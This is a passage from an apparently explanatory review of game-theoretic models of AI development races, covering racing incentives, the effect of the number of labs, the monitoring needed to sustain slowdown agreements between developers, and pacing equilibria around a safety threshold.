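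Katzke and Futerman also give an example that favours building. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds to face the lower risk. Restraint would become the better choice only if an agreement brought the estimate for China below 10%.

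In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in three steps. They begin with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They first lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1 because of the danger, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a stag hunt only when they cut the payoff from racing alone to 3, because winning may not bring lasting dominance, and then raise the payoff from mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation brings benefits of its own.

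Their case against racing depends heavily on doubts about the prize. A small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, which could also steal the leading system or sabotage the project. They don't say whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a state makes its opponent more likely to race by racing itself. If that is true, a state cannot take its rival's speed as given, although the states in Tan's model do.

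The fact that companies and states are going fast doesn't settle the dispute either. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people do from what would serve them. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The cities hurry because of what they believe about the horses, and those beliefs may be wrong.

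### Which assumptions matter most

All these models leave room for mutual restraint if the disaster is bad enough and each side expects the other to hold back. Even Tan's does once waiting by both sides is an option. They differ more over what to do about a rival that races. The basic game makes it possible to change one assumption at a time:

| Change to the basic game | Going slow is better against a slow rival if D is above | Going slow is better against a racing rival if D is above |
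|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 150 |
| A developer that goes slow escapes the disaster | 80 | 56 |
| A second racer adds no danger | 100 | No D is enough |
| Losing the race costs a further 50 | 200 | 275 |
| Losing the race is as bad as a disaster | No D is enough | No D is enough |
| A developer thinks its own racing adds half as much danger as it does | 290 | 350 |

#### Whether the disaster also strikes the loser

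If a developer could escape the disaster by going slow, a loss of 56 would be enough to keep it from racing when its rival races. Because the disaster strikes both, the loss has to be 150 to deter it. The shared risk gives both developers a reason to want a slower race, but it also removes much of the private benefit of being careful. This part of Tan's argument is sound, and it does not depend on assuming that the rival will deploy.

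*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the model by Roussel and colleagues, argues that a pause can serve a state's own interest because the danger is shared. Unlike an ordinary weapon, an uncontrolled AI threatens the country that built it. This is a good argument against being the only country to build it, but a weaker one against starting when a rival is already building it, since the danger then exists either way.

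#### Whether restraint lowers the total risk

A developer facing a racer has a selfish reason to go slow only if its own racing would add to the risk of disaster. In the basic game it adds 15 percentage points, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues about 5. The models by Abraham and colleagues, by Tan and in the forum essay all assume that it adds nothing, so a developer facing a racer has no selfish reason to slow down, however bad the disaster would be.

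Whether a second project adds to the danger probably depends on the kind of disaster. If any hurried project might lose control of its system, two are more dangerous than one. In reply to a comment, the essay's author accepts that if even the loser's AI could cause a disaster, mutual restraint would be the only equilibrium at a high enough risk. If the first system to arrive determines the outcome, a second project matters mainly because it might finish first, and it makes the world safer if it is the more careful of the two.

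#### How bad it is to lose

The fear of losing has a much larger effect in the basic game than in the forum essay's model. If losing subtracts a further 50 from a developer's payoff, a disaster has to subtract more than 200 before the developer goes slow, even against a slow rival. If losing is at least half as bad as a disaster, no disaster is bad enough to make the developer go slow.

This is because "slow" in the basic game means a slower race that somebody still wins, so a developer that goes slow alongside its rival has almost an even chance of losing. In the essay's model, holding back means nobody builds the technology, so nobody can lose. A state that fears domination above all therefore has a selfish reason to accept a verified halt, but not necessarily a speed limit. Such a state would find a speed limit more attractive if the winner promised to share the prize or not to use its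 advantage against the loser.

#### Whether the two sides agree on the risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. In the basic game, however, a developer who worries little about disaster can lead a more worried one to race. Developers can also agree on how bad a disaster would be but disagree about who is likely to cause one. If a developer thinks its own racing adds half as much danger as it does, it races against a slow rival at any D below 290. If both developers make this mistake, both race, and each can sincerely blame the other for most of the danger.

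This may be the hardest assumption to satisfy in practice. Tan cites the heads of several AI companies who justify their speed by saying less careful rivals would otherwise win the race. Evidence of danger could make such people race harder unless it also lowered their confidence in their own precautions.

Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about losing control of AI is rising, citing open letters, American opinion polls, an international summit and new government safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and it shows general worry, which is little evidence of whether a government distrusts its own projects as much as its rival's. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven acknowledges that investment and official rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose from racing.

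## How much speed and danger rivalry adds

Most of the models so far give each competitor two choices, such as going slow or racing. Real developers can also choose anything in between, such as skipping some safety tests or moving part of their computing power from safety work to capability research. Researchers who treat speed as a matter of degree can ask how much faster rivals go than they would under a joint plan, and how much danger that adds.

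### Giving up safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple model that many later papers on AI races cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can win by taking more risk. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. This probability depends only on the winner's precautions, because the other teams never finish.

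A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. When e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, the teams know only that each team's capability, including their own, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more the outcome depends on skill rather than on willingness to take risks.

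Suppose all n teams choose the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount, d. The cut raises its chance of winning by d/μ. The team expects s if it wins and (1 − e)s if it loses, so winning is worth es more than losing, and the cut gains it d × es/μ. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous by d. That matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the cost is d/n. The teams settle where the gain equals the cost:

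s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes every precaution. A team gains the same amount from a small cut in precautions however many teams there are, but it loses less as more teams join, because its own precautions become less likely to be the ones that matter.

| Teams | Chance of disaster, e = 1 and μ = 1 | e = 0.5 and μ = 1 | e = 1 and μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
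| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 40% |

When skill counts for more, with μ at 3, two or three teams take every precaution even if they are bitter rivals, and there is danger only with a fourth team. Better information can increase the risk. With μ and e both at 1, the risk for two teams rises from 50% to 67% if each learns its own capability before choosing how many precautions to take.

A lone team would always choose full safety in this model, so rivalry causes all of the danger. But that follows from the assumption that the only drawback of precautions is that a team may fall behind its rivals. Real safety work takes money and time, which even a team without rivals might not want to spend, and nobody knows of precautions that would make powerful AI perfectly safe. The race is also static, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*. Each team chooses only once, so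 it can't respond to a rival holding back.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of what they call "doom" but delays arrival.

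They find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. This is probably because, much as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a firm's safety spending matters most if that firm builds AGI first, and each additional rival makes that less likely.

#### Racing for something with negative value

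A firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain from it only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the risk of doom is so high that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first firm to build AGI gains 100 if all goes well, and every firm loses 300 if doom occurs, including those that took no part. If the risk of doom is 20%, the firm that gets there first expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. At a 30% risk, it expects 70 − 90 = −20. With five equal firms racing at that risk, each expects 0.2 × 70 − 90 = −76. If one firm quits while the other four carry on and the risk stays the same, it gives up its chance of the prize and expects −90, so it is better off racing. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches.

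In the example, a firm would be better off quitting if that lowered the risk of doom by about five percentage points. One of two firms might lower it that much by leaving, but one of ten probably couldn't. Tan's two states are in a similar trap because Tan assumes that each expects the other to deploy, whereas in this example a crowded market is enough to create the trap.

Bueno de Mesquita tells UChicago Harris that this may explain why firms ask for regulation. They would be like the hockey players who vote for a helmet rule. This explanation would fit the executives who warn about AI while investing billions in it. However, executives who trusted their own precautions more than their rivals' might behave in much the same way, so their behaviour is weak evidence for it.

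#### When a limit on resources backfires

Governments could try to slow a race by restricting computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but raises the risk of doom only when the number of firms exceeds the critical number. With fewer firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers put some of them into safety, according to UChicago Harris. A restriction would then delay AGI but make it more dangerous. In a crowded market, the same restriction would delay AGI and make it safer.

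One plausible reason is that a firm in a small market still expects to profit from AGI, so it has something of its own to protect. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The paper also finds that a cautious public project can sometimes help, although adding a competitor normally makes the race riskier.

Rivalry can either hasten or delay the deployment of a risky AI system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines both effects. An advantage for the first mover can make firms deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiment instead of running its own, a benefit left out of the models that predict a headlong race. When firms hold back for this reason, too few enter to maximise their joint profit.

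### The price of a month's delay

Gan quantifies the effect of rivalry with dates and probabilities. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

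Danger comes from each month of having a system of a given capability and from each step to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the 5% level cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Slowing down therefore gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also adds months of exposure.

The monthly risks add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). An H of 0.12 means a probability of about 11%, and an H of 1.39 means 75%. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. If V is 1%, the month lowers H by 0.01.

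#### Deriving the two hurdles

There are N labs, and each contributes an equal part of the industry's hazard when all go at the same speed. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. If there is none, each lab has a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π. A lab that arrives after T months and has a chance p of winning the prize expects

exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (Πp + B),

where H is the industry's cumulative hazard and r is the monthly discount rate. The chance p comes from the logistic contest function described earlier, whose sensitivity to arrival dates is κ.

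Suppose the labs are level and one considers arriving a month later. Only its own part of the hazard changes, so the industry's hazard falls by V/N and the lab's expected payoff rises by the same proportion. Waiting the extra month reduces the value of its payoff by a proportion r. The delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying that by Π and dividing by the lab's expected stake, Π/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's value.

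The lab accepts the delay if V/N is greater than r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition

V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. If a common rule makes all the labs arrive a month later, the industry's hazard falls by the full V and no lab's chance of the prize changes, so the delay is worthwhile if V > r.

With three labs, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the racing hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. The hurdle under a common rule is 0.25%. In this calibration, each extra month of delay is worth less than the last. Racing labs stop slowing down when another month would lower cumulative hazard by 0.083, while labs under a common rule continue until the reduction falls to 0.0025.

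#### Results

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
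| Three racing labs, κ halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three racing labs, κ doubled | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

In the second row, each lab has the same chance of winning the prize whenever it arrives. The labs still choose their speeds separately, so the remaining difference from the common rule comes from the damage each lab's speed does to the others.

Labs that devote only 0.06% of their computing power to research still finish because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which multiplies it about 2,900 times in 69 months. By the end, 0.06% is over three times as much computing power as the racing labs put into research on their first day. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only about four months, both because of this growth and because Gan assumes that doubling the pace of research takes four times the computing power.

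#### What goes into the model

The 75%, the 18 months and the 50% research share in the first row are inputs. Gan takes the first two from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrative judgements. Gan assumes the 50% share and sets κ to the value that makes racing labs choose it. The first row is therefore not evidence that real labs would go this fast or face this much danger. Gan uses the model to calculate what would happen in the other cases if the first row were right.

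The figures for a common rule depend on how quickly safety knowledge accumulates. The AI Futures Project judged that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats that improvement as the effect of a 12-month pause and derives the rate of learning from it. At that rate, 69 months of learning cuts the danger of a given system by more than 99%, a bold extrapolation from one judgement about one year. If knowledge did not accumulate at all, taking longer would only add exposure, and labs would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule.

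The 75% is also at the high end of expert opinion. When Gan refits the model to a full-speed risk of 25%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, so rivalry adds 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below a full-speed risk of about 12%, the fitting procedure fails. Impatience and the damage that labs ignore then push the research share above 50% even without a contest for the prize.

In surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median risk estimates are 5% to 10%, which is below that limit. The figures are not directly comparable, because the model assumes a rapid takeoff and the survey respondents did not, and the risk given a rapid takeoff should be higher. Still, someone who agrees with the typical researcher might need a different explanation for the speed of the race.

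A short takeoff causes a similar problem. If it lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes racing labs settle at 50%, because each extra month adds so much exposure that delay is worth less. If κ stays at 0.075, the labs put the maximum of 95% into research. Forecasts of the takeoff's length have medians between 9 and 18 months, so a takeoff this short is within the range forecasters consider likely.

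### Why the two causes cannot be added up

Racing labs go faster than a common rule would allow because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the damage its speed does to the others. With three labs, each bears only a third of the damage it causes. Which cause matters more depends on how one frames the question.

If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. Making each lab bear all the damage it causes then lowers it to 6%. In this order, the contest accounts for 63 percentage points of the 69-point drop, or 91%. In the opposite order, making labs bear all the damage lowers the chance from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, so the contest accounts for only 39% of the drop.

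The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that bore all the damage from its own speed would have a hurdle of r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.75%. Because it bears only a third, the hurdle is three times as high, 8.25%. Removing either cause therefore removes most of the danger. Since the 91% figure depends on the order, it does not measure the contest's share of the danger. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65%, or 44% if the full-speed risk is 25%.

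Safety research that works can make labs race harder. In Gan's model, when every lab must put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which is all their remaining computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also set the labs' speed. Gan applies this result to the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but does not limit speed.

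More productive safety research has a similar effect. Suppose each month of it yields 25% more knowledge. If the labs kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they speed up in response, so it falls only to 66%. Safety research still reduces the risk in these cases, but by less than its direct effect alone would.

### Two labs, four labs and shared results

The racing hurdle rises with the number of labs. If Π is three times B, as in the main calibration, the hurdle is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Each additional lab adds a rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the damage that each lab bears.

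These figures apply if the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same as labs join, with each lab accounting for a smaller share. Gan also considers labs that each add a fixed amount of hazard. By Gan's formula for this case, the hurdle is 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 8.0% with four, so labs may slow down when a fourth joins. The total risk still rises with each added lab from one to five, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

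Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan all find that a more crowded race is more dangerous overall. The result holds whether a fixed stock of resources is divided among more firms, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, or each new lab brings its own, as in Gan's. It is less certain whether each competitor also becomes more reckless. Loury's patent-race model and Lee and Wilde's similarly differ on how the number of rivals affects each firm's spending.

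#### Publishing everything

Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, self-interested labs would slow to the speed that a common rule would set. All of them would then work from the same frontier, so no lab could get ahead, and going faster would not improve a lab's chance of winning the prize.

Publication would also stop labs from ignoring the damage they cause. When labs have separate frontiers, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but bears only a third of the damage. If they share a frontier, the same extra research brings every lab's arrival forward by only a third as much, so the lab's own benefit also falls to a third. It then weighs benefit against damage as a joint planner would, which is why publication slows research to 0.06%, while removing the contest alone leaves it at 0.33%.

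In practice, publication would fall well short of this. A delay gives the lab that made a discovery a head start, and any research that labs keep private brings back part of the contest. The model also leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals might use the published findings, and it includes no reason for a lab to agree to publish. A lab that kept its best results secret while reading everyone else's would have the advantage that publication is meant to remove.

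### When one lab slows down alone

Gan tests what one lab can achieve without a common rule by fixing that lab's research share at a low level and letting the other two labs choose theirs.

| Research share of the lab that slows down | Its rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three slowed down | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
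| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, the chance of catastrophe would be about 61% if the rivals stayed at 50%, and their response lowers it by only another four points. Most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab reducing its own contribution to the danger, which starts at a third of the total.

#### Whether rivals follow

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that one firm can lead others to slow down. According to UChicago Harris, they find that if one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment must be credible because rivals would have no reason to respond to a promise they expected the firm to break.

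In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one lab slows down depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down too. But if there are many labs and each had only a small chance of winning before, the better chance also makes each month of head start worth more, which is a reason to speed up.

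For a small amount of restraint, the first effect is stronger if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). With two labs, N(N − 2) is zero, so the rival always slows down, in agreement with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. With three labs, it is 3, which equals Π/B in the main calibration, so a little restraint by one lab has no effect on the others. With four labs, it is 8, so the others would slow down only if the prize were more than eight times as large as B. With a prize three times as large as B, they would speed up.

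In the three-lab case, more drastic restraint by one lab does slow its rivals. When one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%, and each rival's rises to about 49%. By Gan's formulas, the rivals' hurdle then falls from 8.3% to roughly 7.6%. That is still about 30 times the hurdle under a common rule, because the two rivals are racing each other.

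The disagreement is about whether rivals speed up or slow down when one firm holds back, and the response may be small either way. A firm that slows down in the hope that others will follow has less reason to worry about provoking its rivals in a two-way race than in a crowded one. The number of rivals that don't hold back matters at least as much, since they can keep racing each other.

#### Who gains

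The same formulas show that a lab that slows down sharply lowers its own payoff and raises its rivals'. With B at 100 and the prize at 300, each of the three labs has an expected payoff of about 48 when all of them race. If one cuts its research share to 0.06%, its payoff falls to about 38, while each rival's more than doubles, to about 101. The rivals gain both from the lower risk and from the better chance of winning the prize, which the restrained lab has almost given up. A lab that cuts its share only to 10% loses at most 3% of its payoff, but lowers the chance of catastrophe by just seven percentage points.

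If a common rule holds all three labs to a research share of 0.06%, each expects a payoff of nearly 160, more than three times what it gets from racing. But a lab that went back to 50% while the others kept to the rule would raise its own payoff to about 224 and cut each of the others' to about 54. The others could not respond, because labs in this model choose a single research share for the whole takeoff period. Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any time, so a firm thinking of breaking away must also consider how its rival will respond.

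## Agreements to slow down, and when breaking them pays

The labs in Gan's model could not respond when one of them broke a common rule, but real rivals can. An agreement that no outside authority enforces depends on this ability to respond. Each side keeps its word because it expects that breaking the agreement would lead the other side to race.

### How likely detection has to be

Take the two-developer game with D = 0, where a disaster destroys the prize and does no other harm. Both developers agree to go slow, which is worth 47.5 to each. One of them considers racing in secret. If the other never notices, the defector gets 67.5. If the other notices at once and races too, both get 30. With q as the chance of detection, the defector expects

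67.5 × (1 − q) + 30 × q = 67.5 − 37.5q.

This falls to 47.5 when q reaches 20/37.5, or about 53%. A defector gains 20 if it goes undetected, and detection lowers its payoff by 37.5.

Monitoring can therefore miss almost half of all breaches and still make defection unprofitable on average. The share it can miss depends on the stakes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) relates an agreement's stability to how the increase in the first defector's chance of winning compares with the protection from disaster that both sides lose. Both factors matter in the basic game, as does the speed of detection, because a defector keeps part of its lead if its rival notices late.

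| Case | Keeping the pact | Undetected defection | Detected defection | Detection chance that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game, D = 0 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 30 | 53% |
| D = 50 | 45 | 55 | 10 | 22% |
| A lone racer wins 70% of the time, not 90% | 47.5 | 52.5 | 30 | 22% |
| Late detection leaves the defector with 40 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 40 | 73% |
| Late detection leaves the defector with 50 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 50 | No chance is enough |

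A 53% chance of detection removes the motive to defect, but it protects a developer poorly against a rival that defects anyway through misjudgement or overconfidence. The honest developer then expects 0.53 × 30 + 0.47 × 7.5, or about 19.5, when it would have expected 30 if both had raced from the start. With monitoring this weak, a developer should sign only if it thinks its rival is more than 37.5% likely to comply.

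### Whether the other side would race back

The calculation assumes that a developer who discovers a breach will race. At D = 0 it should, because racing brings 30 and staying slow brings 7.5. In the basic game, racing back remains the better reply until D reaches 150, and defection stops being tempting at 100, so the threat to race is credible whenever a developer is tempted to defect.

That depends on the second racer adding less danger than the first. Suppose two racers together created a 60% chance of disaster instead of 40%. A developer whose rival broke the pact would then race in response only if D was below about 36, but breaking the pact would still be worthwhile for D up to 100. Between those values, even perfect monitoring would not deter a developer from defecting, because its rival's best reply would be to stay slow. This is a game of chicken, named after the contest in which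 two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, but it goes only as far as detecting a violation and does not settle what response would deter one. People also may not calculate as the theory assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants tended to drop safety when they fell behind.

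### Why repeated games are a poor guide

The usual theory of cooperation without enforcement concerns games that the same players play many times. Suppose the two developers competed for a fresh prize of 100 in every round, and each threatened to race forever after a single defection. A defector would gain 20 in the current round and lose 17.5 in every later one. If δ is the chance that another round follows, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so the pact holds when

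17.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 20,

which gives δ ≥ 20/37.5, the same 53%. A long enough relationship can thus sustain restraint even between developers who care only about themselves.

Once a developer wins a winner-take-all race, no later round remains in which to punish it for breaking an agreement. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the game, and a state may rush to deploy even at an expected loss. Defection can also make the race end sooner. If the model by Abraham and colleagues allowed for this, the threat of permanent acceleration would probably deter defection even less.

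In a race, then, the 53% has to be the chance that the rival notices the breach and responds in time. Suppose a secret racer would need 12 months to make its lead decisive, and that monitors are equally likely to find the breach in each month it stays hidden. The chance of finding it within 12 months is 1 − e^(−12/a), where a is the average time to detection in months. That chance is 53% when a is about 16. If the secret racer needed only three months, the average time to detection would have to be under four months.

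### A pause with a shrinking deadline

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same principle to a pause between a leading country and a follower. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breach is worth 3.2 to the country that commits it, and a race is worth 1.0. The chance of detection needed to deter a breach is therefore (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and the difference from 53% shows how much the threshold depends on them.

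More generally, the longer a pause lasts, the less time the follower would need to catch up in secret, because both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months. The follower starts six months behind. If it broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. A secret programme that began a year into the pause would need 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would need 5.7. Neither side advances before the programme begins, so an observer who watched only the gap in capability would see no change.

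To keep the chance of detection at 32%, monitors must detect a breach within an average of 31 months at the start, but within 15 months after two years. Each country pays for monitoring in proportion to its intensity, and in Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the cost exceeds the gain from cooperating. With a one-month delay between discovering a breach and restarting development, this happens after 14.8 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up even at the start, and the necessary monitoring would not be worth the cost to either country.

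Gan's model can also turn into the game of chicken. In the main example, a country that discovers a breach prefers racing, worth 1.0, to waiting, worth 0.6. Gan then replaces the assumed risks with those of the takeoff model, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather tolerate a breach than race, so no amount of monitoring can deter one. The threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough. The agreement then holds for about four months before monitoring becomes too expensive.

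These dates are as uncertain as the payoffs and costs they are based on. The conclusion that the deadline shrinks depends on fewer assumptions, mainly that a paused country can keep adding computing power. If an agreement also limited computing power, the deadline would shrink more slowly.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, presents a model in which restraint can last without a treaty. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives at a rate that stays constant or rises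 with the firm's distance from the threshold.

A firm's profit at any moment is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Profit rises with the firm's own progress and falls with its rival's, and equal progress by both firms raises both profits. The disaster has no other effect on the firms, as when D = 0 in the basic game.

The paper compares two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other advance together at speed g if they are at the threshold, pause until safety catches up if they are slightly above it, and race if they are far above it. A firm that is behind races until it draws level, while the leader either waits or continues, whichever gives it the higher payoff.

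#### Three regions

At the threshold, racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g, so if both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) is lower than that difference, racing together pays both firms more than pacing together, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. The firms then have no shared interest in slowing down, and the only reason to want them to is the benefit to other people.

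The second cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a leader whose rival never slows down. Because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead, only the leader can reduce it by slowing down. If the hazard is above this cutoff, the leader gains by staying at the threshold for a while, even though its rival is closing in and will race afterwards. Racing at all times is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. Between the two cutoffs, both racing at all times and pacing are equilibria.

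Suppose g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, and the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. The last column of the table gives the longest delay in observing the rival at which pacing survives, calculated from the paper's formulas with a discount rate of 3. Time is in arbitrary units, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibria without a delay | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
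|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | Racing and pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | Racing and pacing | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | Racing and pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Pacing | Any |

#### Hidden progress

If its rival can speed up without delay, a firm that breaks away gains almost nothing. It is choosing between both firms pacing and both firms racing, so pacing can last whenever it leaves both better off than racing. This is a much weaker requirement than in the basic game.

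However, AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, which is when the rival first sees it. A firm that races in secret builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react, and can keep that lead afterwards. With a lag of 0.61, the lead is about 0.30, which makes the firm's profit 36% higher than if its rival had stayed level. At a hazard of 0.9, the extra profit just offsets the danger of the race that follows, so with a longer lag a firm gains by defecting. Firms that want a pact to last may therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release.

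Pacing can also come too late. With a hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level with each other and already more than about 0.06 above the threshold do better to race on than to wait for safety to catch up. A firm racing at full speed gets that far above the threshold in about an eighth of a time unit if the threshold advances at half the firm's speed.

#### Faster safety progress and impatience

When the safety threshold moves faster, firms give up less growth by pacing, and both cutoffs fall. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers them from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. At a constant hazard of 0.4, firms that could only race would then be able to pace. In the earlier model, safety knowledge made every speed less dangerous, and labs responded to more productive safety research by speeding up, which lost them part of the benefit. Here, safety progress instead raises the speed at which firms can advance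 without any danger. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when the threshold moves almost as fast as the firms do.

Impatient firms are more likely to race, but only if the hazard grows as they get further ahead of safety. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard grows this way, and racing is as bad for the firms as it would be under a constant hazard of 0.9. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 8 would lower the equivalent constant hazard to about 0.41, below the lower cutoff, because the firms would care less about the later, more dangerous part of the race. Patience matters here because it gives that later danger more weight, whereas in a repeated game it supports cooperation by making future punishment matter more.

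Self-interested restraint is also not always the safest kind. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the two firms take turns developing above the threshold, and both get higher payoffs than they would from pacing. A regulator therefore could not assume that two companies cooperating smoothly were staying within safe limits.

### Reciprocity near and far from the prize

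In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) reach a less hopeful result about races that are nearly over. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that earn more instead of calculating the best one. Their 100 players meet in pairs and need W steps to reach the prize. A safe player takes one step per round. An unsafe player takes s steps, but with probability p it suffers a disaster that wipes out its gains. Players also earn a small benefit along the way.

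Some players always act safely, some never do, and some are conditionally safe. A conditionally safe player acts safely in the first round and then copies what its opponent did in the previous round, a strategy that does well in many repeated games.

When the prize is near, it outweighs everything players earn on the way. Suppose it is worth 100 per round to a safe player who wins it alone, and s is 1.5. Two safe players share it and get 50 each per round. Two unsafe players finish sooner, so each gets 75 × (1 − p). An unsafe player who meets a safe one gets 150 × (1 − p), while the safe one gets nothing.

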